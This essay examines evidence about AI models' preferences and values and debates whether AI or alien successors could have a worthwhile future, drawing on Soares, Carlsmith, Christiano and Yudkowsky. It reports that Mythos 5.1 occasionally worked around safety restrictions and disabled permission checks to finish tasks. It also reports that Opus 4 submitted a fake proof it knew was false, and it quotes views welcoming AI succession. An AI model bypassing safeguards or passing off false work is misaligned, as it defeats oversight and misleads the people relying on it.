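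Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes a larger test from September 2026 with 3,640 tasks. The lowest-rated tasks again involved things such as sabotage and harassment. A second test varied one feature of a task at a time. The more inventive a task was, the more likely the model was to pick it, and this effect did not level off even at the top of the range. The model also liked having control over the outcome and slightly preferred harder tasks. The two cards used different tests, but if the preference really did shift from easy to hard work in sixteen months, such preferences depend on details of training as well as on the human writing that all the models learn from.

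A model gives up nothing by picking one task over another, so Anthropic also tested what Mythos 5.1 would give up. The model chose between improving its own circumstances, such as by gaining the ability to end conversations, and being more helpful to users. It chose its own circumstances in 25% of these trades, but almost never when that meant more than trivial harm to people. In 71% of the responses where it chose its own circumstances, it reasoned that users would benefit too. Excluding those responses lowers the 25% to 13%.

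Few people are this unselfish, so the models' preferences can be kind without being very human. Their unselfishness fits Greenblatt's guess that AIs will care mostly about things other than their own experiences better than it fits Barnett's suggestion that AIs might pursue goals because success feels good.

### What they value in conversation

In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Saffron Huang and colleagues studied the values Claude expresses in ordinary use. They took 700,000 conversations people had with Claude during one week in February 2025 and kept the roughly 308,000 that called for some judgment rather than just facts. A language model identified 3,307 different values in Claude's replies. The most common were helpfulness, professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness. Claude strongly supported the user's values in about 28% of conversations and strongly resisted them in 3%,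 mostly when the user wanted something unethical.

People recognize and approve of these values, which counts in Barnett's favor. But the most common ones describe a good employee rather than the good life described by Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, which includes beauty, friendship and adventure. Claude did express many other values when they were relevant, such as healthy boundaries in advice about relationships. But a user had brought up the subject each time, so we can't tell whether Claude would promote any values without being asked.

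In 2026 Anthropic used an automated tool to look for expressions of feeling in about 20,000 conversations between Mythos 5.1 and users of its chat website. About 74.5% were neutral, 24% positive and 1.5% negative. The positive ones mostly involved working well with someone, and 90% of the negative ones involved failing at a task. Again, we might expect a conscientious employee to sound like this.

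### Two copies with nothing to do

To see what Claude Opus 4 would do without a user, Anthropic had two copies talk to each other, telling them something like "You have complete freedom." In 90–100% of conversations, they soon turned to philosophical questions about consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most were writing about cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank space for silence. In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average. One transcript had 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had not trained the model to behave this way.

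The result looks a lot like the mind that repeats one perfect experience. When Anthropic showed Opus 4 the transcripts, it described the conversations as joyful and thought they should continue if the copies had any experience at all. But a model might describe many conversations as joyful without steering toward them. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before reaching the blissful stage. The best evidence therefore suggests that, given the choice, they would thank each other and stop.

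The drift may also have been an accident of the setup. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Bowman and Fish of Anthropic, the interviewer called it "some sort of feedback loop". If each reply is just 10% more effusive than the one before, 30 replies make the conversation about 17 times as effusive, even though neither copy was aiming for that. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* considers other explanations. Identical copies may lose track of which one they are, or they may fall back on spiritual language because it requires less memory of what came before. If so, the blissful language would be a sign of confusion rather than satisfaction. Opus 4 also reached this state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, including some where it had been playing a harmful role, which suggests that it could end up there whatever task it had been given.

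Later models stopped doing this. In April 2026 Anthropic published results from 200 conversations for each of several models, again with 30 turns and an invitation to act freely. About 32% of the conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.1 ended in bliss, but none did for models from the 4.5 generation onward. Copies of Opus 4.6 instead ended by trading single emoji in 57% of conversations. With Claude Mythos Preview, the newest of these models, 55% ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation wouldn't end. Some pairs began by inventing a small task or question to pursue together but drifted away from it within a few turns. Anthropic concluded that the models lacked direction when nobody gave them a goal.

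The September 2026 card doesn't include this test, but Anthropic scored recent models for unprompted prayers, mantras and proclamations about the cosmos, and found no meaningful differences among the models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards in detail, wrote that the welfare assessment for Fable 5.2, a newer version released in November, contained few surprises (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

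By the 4.5 generation, the conversations were still repetitive but no longer blissful. One generation ended in rapture and the next in polite goodbyes, so we can probably learn little about a deep goal from what the models repeat. The repetition itself might be more revealing, but these copies had no task, no memory of earlier conversations and nobody else to talk to. Two people in that position might also have little left to say after thirty turns.

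### Fifty metaphors for time

Repetition also shows up when models answer a single question many times. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers from each. In nearly all of the 1,250 answers, time was a river or, less often, a weaver.

The researchers also tested other open-ended requests from real users, each with many good answers. They measured how similar two answers were on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8, even with settings meant to encourage variety. Different models' answers were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82.

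A future run by many different AIs would not necessarily be varied. If companies train their models on similar data and reward similar answers, a thousand AIs might fill a thousand regions of space with much the same thing. The models would have learned a human taste in metaphors but lost most of the differences between people's tastes. Even if everyone in a society had a very good idea of fun, the society would lose much of the value of variety if they all had the same one.

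But the models answered each request without seeing their earlier answers. Many people would also keep comparing time to a river if they forgot each answer before being asked for another metaphor. A mind that remembered giving the same answer fifty times might try something else.

An experiment in the April 2026 card suggests that it might. Anthropic tested what happened when a user repeatedly sent Mythos Preview the word "hi". After about seven confused replies, the model usually settled on a way to make the exchange more interesting and kept developing it for 50 to 100 turns. In one conversation, it wrote about eleven animals from Hi-topia on a quest to defeat the villain Lord Bye-ron. Anthropic described each conversation as creative and unique. Eventually, though, the replies shrank to one or two emoji or a "hi".

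Language models can produce a lot of variety from very little, but they don't reliably sustain it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 made the same main points in interviews as another of its models, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic didn't find this surprising, since the models share a long document describing the character and values it wants them to have.

### From picking tasks to running a galaxy

All of this evidence comes from models that companies trained further, after pretraining, to be helpful and harmless. Barnett's argument is about how human writing alone would shape an AI whose developers failed to align it. The studies can't separate the effect of human writing from that of the later training, which may account for much of the kindness they found.

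That training also makes it hard to trust what the models say about themselves. *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare* argues that Claude Opus 4.7 appears to have learned to give approved answers about itself. In 93.9% of its interview responses, Mythos 5.1 noted that it might be answering positively only because of its training. Anthropic points out that this remark may also come from the training data. When the outside group Eleos AI Research interviewed Opus 4, small changes in the questions could lead it to insist that it was a person or to dismiss itself as a pattern-matching system.

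The models' behavior is better evidence, and it mostly supports Barnett. Carlsmith, who was about to take a job at Anthropic when he wrote the essay, observes that misbehaving AIs have so far mostly pursued goals that people can recognize, such as finishing a task. The behavior described in the September 2026 card is consistent with this. In fewer than 0.01% of the uses Anthropic monitored internally, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety restrictions or started helper programs with their permission checks turned off, but it did so to complete the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. Carlsmith thinks people who learn from AIs' strange failures should also consider how rare those failures are.

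Even so, Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that current models' motivations would look very strange if we really understood them. He imagines one AI that values honesty and another that values "schmonesty". The two behave the same in every test, but schmonesty differs from honesty in some other situations.

The Opus 4 card may contain an example of such a difference. During training, the model had to prove a mathematical inequality. It worked out that the inequality is false when all three variables equal −1, and wrote in its private reasoning that it should be honest about this. Then it submitted a plausible-looking proof anyway. Perhaps it valued honesty less than completing the task, or perhaps it valued something close to honesty that allowed fake proofs.

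Such differences could matter enormously if an AI had great power. Carlsmith accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that an AI that pursued slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as possible would create a world with almost no value, unless it also gave real weight to something exactly right. He also accepts that current methods probably don't produce goals that are exactly right. The most extreme version of a familiar value may be as grotesque as the most facelike image in the dispute over Grace's comparison. For example, an AI that tried to maximize helpfulness might create trillions of beings who did nothing but make trivial requests. Mythos 5.1 preferred the most inventive tasks in the test, but nobody knows what it would choose if it could search through every possible task, or whether people would see any point in the task it chose.

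Carlsmith thinks alien motivations need not lead to disaster. Image classifiers can make mistakes on doctored images that would never fool a person, yet they are reliable enough for many uses. Similarly, an AI with somewhat alien motives could follow instructions and refuse to seize power in the situations it actually meets, even if its developers would be unhappy with the future it would build with unlimited power. But the misaligned AIs that Barnett defends would run the future themselves, with nobody left to instruct them, so their motives would need to produce a future we would be happy with.

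## An alien civilization worth welcoming

Many people who argue that consciousness is not enough would welcome minds far stranger than any language model. In a 2022 essay written in Soares's voice, Soares and Bensinger look forward to building silicon minds with new kinds of joy and meeting aliens who change our ideas of what is good. Soares expects the best possible future to look unrecognizably alien, but he also expects AI built with anything like current methods to turn everything within reach into a wasteland. He explains how he can hold both views by grading possible futures and guessing how likely each grade is.

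### Seven grades of future

The grades apply to the part of the universe that we could reach before running into the limits set by cosmic expansion or the defended borders of another civilization:

- **Strong Utopia:** the future has at least 95% of the value it could have had.
- **Weak Utopia:** more than 5% is lost, but the future is at least as good as filling that space with glorious human civilizations, where lives are more satisfying and far fewer bad things happen for no reason.
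- **Pretty Good:** worse than that, but at least as good as filling the space with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022.
- **Conscious Meh:** worse again, but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience.
- **Unconscious Meh:** the same range of value, with little or no experience.
- **Weak Dystopia:** worse than an empty universe.
- **Strong Dystopia:** about as bad as physically possible.

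Conscious Meh covers a huge range. If a Pretty Good future contains 10³⁰ fairly happy lives, a future with a thousandth as many and nothing else of note would be Conscious Meh, even though it would contain about 10¹⁶ happy lives for every human who has ever lived. A reader who asked which definition of value to use was told in the discussion to use their own, so the grade also depends on who is grading. Soares would probably put the contented paperclip makers in Conscious Meh, while a hedonist might put them in Pretty Good or higher.

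Soares calls his odds "very rough, unstable, and off-the-cuff", and they don't come from any model. If humans build a misaligned superintelligence, he gives odds of 1 to 9 between Conscious Meh and Unconscious Meh, and almost no chance of anything better. If a random alien species arrives tomorrow and takes over with a superintelligence that does what the aliens want, he gives Pretty Good a chance of about 43%. If humans somehow never built superintelligence and no aliens ever interfered, he gives the two utopias a combined chance of about 82%.

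Soares prefers the aliens to the AI because evolution probably shaped them. Evolution favors whatever lasts and multiplies, and he thinks goals that arise this way are more likely to overlap with ours than goals that arise from making an AI smart as quickly as possible. Some aliens may also have come to care about strangers in much the way our ancestors did. But overlap could make things worse, since aliens who care about pain might want more of it. He expects the best and the worst alien futures to come from conscious species, and guesses that sadistic species are rare.

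Much of the gap between aliens and AIs comes from a guess about consciousness. Soares is about 90% confident that if we made hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs at random, fewer than 1% would be conscious. The remaining 10% is about what he gives to Conscious Meh. If consciousness turned out to be common in machines, he says, he could see more worlds where misaligned AI led to a good outcome. So he thinks consciousness would help, though his odds still imply that most futures with conscious misaligned AIs would be poor. (His table rounds chances below 0.5% to roughly zero, so as many as one in twenty of these futures could be Pretty Good.)

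Soares expects so little machine consciousness partly because something can steer the world effectively without any experience. He imagines a time machine that takes a random series of actions, then resets time and tries again until a series fills the universe with paperclips. From the outside, it would seem to settle planets and outwit its enemies, but it does no thinking. Nobody can build such a machine, and the example shows only that this kind of power doesn't require consciousness. How often real minds would lack consciousness depends on how consciousness works, and Soares has only fragments of a theory about that.

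### Squiggles and brethren

Soares also sorts aliens by whether they are conscious and what they do with their galaxies. "Squiggle maximizer" is his name for a paperclip maximizer, because he expects a real one to fill space with some tiny, pointless molecular shape. "Alien brethren" want very different things from us, but we would be right to celebrate those differences. The table shows his guesses about how common each kind is.

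| | Conscious | Not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| **Squiggle maximizer** | Least common | Second most common |
| **Alien brethren** | Third most common | Most common |

Soares guesses that the most common aliens feel nothing but are ones we would be glad to meet. He thinks people might decide on reflection that they would rather share the universe with crystals that have no feelings but a fascinating culture than never meet any aliens. He is also not sure that having experiences is what makes a being matter morally. This is hard to reconcile with *Value is Fragile*, which holds that a universe nobody experiences might as well not exist, although the crystals' human neighbors would experience this one. Still, Soares would be much more confident in the value of the aliens' region if they could experience it themselves.

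Soares mentions that conscious brethren would have complex and interesting minds, a remarkable history and a very strange culture. They might also care about their children in ways that faintly resemble human love. But most of these traits would not distinguish them from conscious squiggle makers, since the contented paperclip makers could have them too, along with friendships and traditions.

Brethren and squiggle makers differ more clearly in how they use resources they don't need. Suppose two civilizations, one of each kind, have equally rich cultures and control a billion galaxies each. The brethren live in all of theirs, while the squiggle makers live in one and turn the rest into squiggles. The squiggle makers' future then contains a billionth as much culture, and they would give up even that if they found a way to make squiggles without it. So their civilization could be pleasant to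 visit and still have very little of the value its galaxies could have held.

Soares also thinks much of an alien civilization's value might come from our dealings with it, including the fairness of letting the aliens have their share of the universe. We can set this aside by imagining aliens we never meet. He guesses their region would probably still be better than an empty one, but he wouldn't value it as highly as ours. If our region were three times as large as theirs, we could make the two equal by giving them a third of our stars, but he thinks we probably shouldn't.

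He treats our excitement about meeting aliens as a clue to what we value, though a fallible one. It can mislead us quite badly, since people also find wars and predators exciting. An interesting culture isn't enough to make a civilization welcome, as one alien species in Yudkowsky's fiction illustrates.

### The Super Happy People

In Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a human starship meets the Babyeaters, a rational alien species with a strong moral tradition. That tradition centers on eating most of their own children, who are conscious and suffer terribly. The Babyeaters have a complex culture and interesting minds, but hardly anyone would want them to fill the galaxy as they are.

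The Super Happy People are much harder to object to. They have removed pain from their own lives, and for them conversation and sex are the same activity. All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis* argues that they undermine the story's message, because the usual reasons for disliking a future of pure pleasure don't apply to them. They have friends, make new things and learn about the outside world. They came to the star out of curiosity, like everyone else, and were happy to find strangers there.

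They are also kind. They feel pain when others suffer, but they consider this a flaw in their design. A reader of *Three Worlds Decide*, the chapter in which they propose a bargain, points out that they plan to replace this sympathy with a painless desire to help. They would still care about others, unlike the unsympathetic minds discussed earlier.

Under the bargain, humans would give up pain and embarrassment. Each species would also adopt some of the others' values, so the Super Happies would learn to enjoy art and humor, and humans would want to eat babies that were not yet conscious. The Super Happies are far more advanced than the other two species and intend to go ahead whether or not the others agree.

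Some readers think the Super Happies are right about pain. One argues in a comment on *Super Happy People* that pain is a warning signal, and that people who no longer needed the warning could do without pain. If children needed painful experiences to learn and develop, the Super Happies should be open to persuasion, because they value learning too. If they heard all the reasons and still preferred painless childhoods, we would probably come to agree with them. Another reader suggests turning pain off by default but letting people turn it back on, which would protect children while leaving adults the choice.

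Others object that the bargain is one-sided, because jokes and paintings don't make up for losing a large part of what makes people who they are. One reader notes that the Babyeaters refused the same kind of offer, and doubts that even fair-minded Babyeaters would have proposed it if they had been stronger. In one of the story's two endings, humanity accepts. In the other, the crew blows up a human colony's star while many people are still there, to cut off the Super Happies' route to the rest of humanity.

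The objections mostly concern what the Super Happies would do to people who want to stay as they are. If they had never met us, their civilization would have nearly everything on Yudkowsky's list in *Value is Fragile*. They are conscious, enjoy varied experiences and make real discoveries. It would be strange to call their future almost worthless, even if someone who values grief, or thinks that love should hurt when a loved one suffers, can still say that something is missing. It seems that a future can be good even if nobody in it has certain things that humans prize, which makes it harder to say how much of human nature a successor has to share.

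### The charge of chauvinism

In a critique Carlsmith describes, Hanson accuses people who worry about AI risk of "othering" AIs by treating them as a hostile group because they are different. He also thinks these people want too much control over the values that will shape the future, and argues that our human descendants will by default have values that seem strange to us too. Carlsmith finds parts of this critique implausible but thinks it points to a real discomfort, since the reasoning behind fears of AI risk could also make most humans look like paperclippers to one another.

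Some people go further and would welcome replacement. Sutton thinks humanity should prepare for AI to succeed it and shouldn't resist. Daniel Faggella, who writes and organizes events about life after humanity, wants people to build a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it decide the future. He thinks it should be conscious and should also keep developing new abilities and exploring new forms of value. So even a prominent supporter of AI succession thinks consciousness is not enough. Soares also sets conditions but is much more pessimistic about meeting them by default.

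In a 2024 essay on whether the future should be human, the blogger Scott Alexander considers what our AI successors might lack. They might not be conscious or separate individuals. Even a paperclip maximizer would study physics, but it might have no use for music. Alexander also imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Solar System, and he would still want to resist if the aliens were conscious individuals who loved art. That seems right, and it means we can object to our successors killing us without claiming to be better than they are.

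A reader of the essay asked why someone would care about the future of an adopted child but not of a child built from electronic parts. Soares would care about both, since he believes that machines can be people and that we should respect digital people as much as biological ones. But we know more about the adopted child, who has a human brain and will probably grow up to care about many familiar things. We can infer much less about what a machine will want from the materials it is made of.

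### What cosmopolitanism asks for

Soares, like Yudkowsky, regards cosmopolitanism as a human value. His main reply to the charge of chauvinism is that this value favors some futures over others and doesn't require us to be equally happy with whatever any mind wants. If we gave equal weight to every possible set of preferences, each set would cancel out against one that ranked the same futures in the opposite order, and we would have no reason to prefer a galaxy of friends to a galaxy of paperclips.

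To show what this standard involves, Soares imagines ant-people who trade with humans only because humans are too well defended to kill. Humans could still be fond of them and treat them fairly without getting any kindness back. But if the ant-people were about to wipe out the Fuzzies, a gentle species that hasn't yet developed advanced technology, a cosmopolitan would bargain for the Fuzzies' safety, and wouldn't care less about them as a compromise with the ant-people, who don't care about them at all. Soares also imagines humans finding a region overrun by something that looks vaguely alive but has no conscious experience. They might keep a little of it in a museum and clean up the rest.

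He doesn't think any standard outside of minds could settle such questions. If we found sand on a distant planet that happened to spell out goals in Morse code, we would have no reason to adopt them. When people call human values narrow or cruel, they are using deeper values that they also hold.

This is a good answer to the complaint that a standard must be biased because humans hold it, but people can still apply a fair standard in a biased way. A judge can sincerely believe in equality and still go easy on relatives. Soares thinks ordinary humans would probably reach some kind of utopia, while a random alien species would more likely not even reach Pretty Good. We might expect a human to guess this whether or not it was true, and he admits that having only one intelligent species to generalize from is a problem.

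### Which AIs would be good successors?

In 2018 Christiano called this his best guess for the most important question in moral philosophy at the time. People can leave most moral questions until they have safe, powerful AI to help them, but they may need an answer to this one before they build that AI.

He illustrated it with a plan he called implausible. Researchers would simulate the Earth, restarting if necessary, until evolution produced an intelligent species with a civilization slightly less mature than ours. They would then show the simulated people the real world and put them in charge. Because these people would live in computers, they could think much faster than we do and would have little to fear from ecological disaster. They would also be better placed to align their own AI, since it wouldn't be so much faster than they were.

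The researchers would have to decide whether the simulated people deserved this trust. Christiano suggested considering what they would do in our place, if they had to either hand control to a simulated civilization of their own or risk extinction. His rule was that we should release them with a probability equal to the chance we thought they would follow the same rule. A critic pointed out that a civilization willing to trust anyone would be a bad choice, because putting it in charge could mean putting a random civilization in charge. The critic also thought that predicting the politics of an alien species might be as hard as aligning an AI. Christiano thought researchers could learn a great deal by running the simulation under many different conditions, though he agreed that creating the civilization would be incredibly difficult.

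Under this plan, a species would earn our trust by following something like the golden rule, even if its tastes were nothing like ours. Another participant distinguished two ways that trusting such a species could be good. The species might do things with our part of the universe that we would value. Or our policy might be correlated with similar policies elsewhere, so that other civilizations would sometimes put minds like ours in charge. Christiano leaned slightly toward the second. If that is the main benefit, a good successor need not do much that we would value.

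One reader objected that the answer to the original question is obvious, because any AI whose future we would welcome must share our values at some level. That is true, but an AI could share broad values, such as our concern for others and our sense of fairness, without sharing our taste in music, or even our view of pain. Christiano cared much more about a successor's preferences than about its experiences, so he would probably prefer an AI with these broad values but no feelings to a conscious one that wanted only squiggles.

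Soares doubts that an evolution-like process would be a safe way to get such values. He thinks that if developers raised AIs together in a big pen and rewarded them for multiplying, the result would still kill everyone. The AIs would be built very differently from animals, and the pen would differ from a natural environment in many ways that would turn out to matter. This objection applies less to Christiano's plan because he would simulate a whole biosphere and then check how its inhabitants behave, but his plan is far harder to carry out.

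### Good neighbors who love paperclips

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith separates two worries that people often combine. One is that misaligned AIs will kill everyone and take their property. The other is that AIs will fill the universe with things of no value, even if they hurt nobody.

To consider the second worry alone, Carlsmith imagines a group of kind, law-abiding humans who spend their spare money on paperclips. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors and fans of noise music. But they are also unusually productive, and over several decades of fair trade and honest politics they become more powerful than all other groups combined. They will always respect everyone's rights and leave everyone else plenty of room to live well, but they will turn most of the galaxies into paperclips.

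Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste. But it would be a different kind of wrong from a massacre and wouldn't justify the same response. Distant galaxies don't belong to us, so a dispute over them is more like two countries racing to settle empty land than one resisting an invasion. We could compete for the galaxies, but we wouldn't have the right to attack the paperclip lovers. Carlsmith also thinks that if someone woke up among peaceful aliens who made paperclips, had little happiness and caused no suffering, they should probably leave the aliens mostly alone. A strict utilitarian with enough power might instead turn the aliens' factories, and eventually their bodies, into something that produced more pleasure.

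By this standard, the Super Happies are better than the paperclip lovers at filling galaxies but worse at respecting other people. So a mind that respects others may not be a good choice to run the universe, and the reverse is also possible.

Carlsmith is unusually open to extending this respect to minds that may not be conscious. He imagines aliens whose concept of being "schmonscious" differs slightly from our concept of being conscious, and who might decide that we aren't schmonscious because we don't introspect in quite the right way. We wouldn't want them to ignore our wishes for that reason. He admits that if consciousness isn't required, we need another way to explain why a person deserves a vote and a thermostat doesn't. He tentatively suggests looking at how sophisticated a mind is, how much it acts as an agent, and whether we might have cooperated with it in other circumstances.

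Respect may also involve sharing some power. Yudkowsky once proposed that a superintelligence should carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly the goals people would share if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. He wanted to include all of humanity, not just the programmers, partly out of fairness. Carlsmith argues that if we already shared the world with intelligent AIs that mattered morally, the same fairness would probably require including them. Leaving them out because they aren't human would be speciesist, and if different values justified leaving them out, many humans could be left out too. He would not extend this tolerance to AIs that wanted to murder people, keep conscious slaves or torture minds in private.
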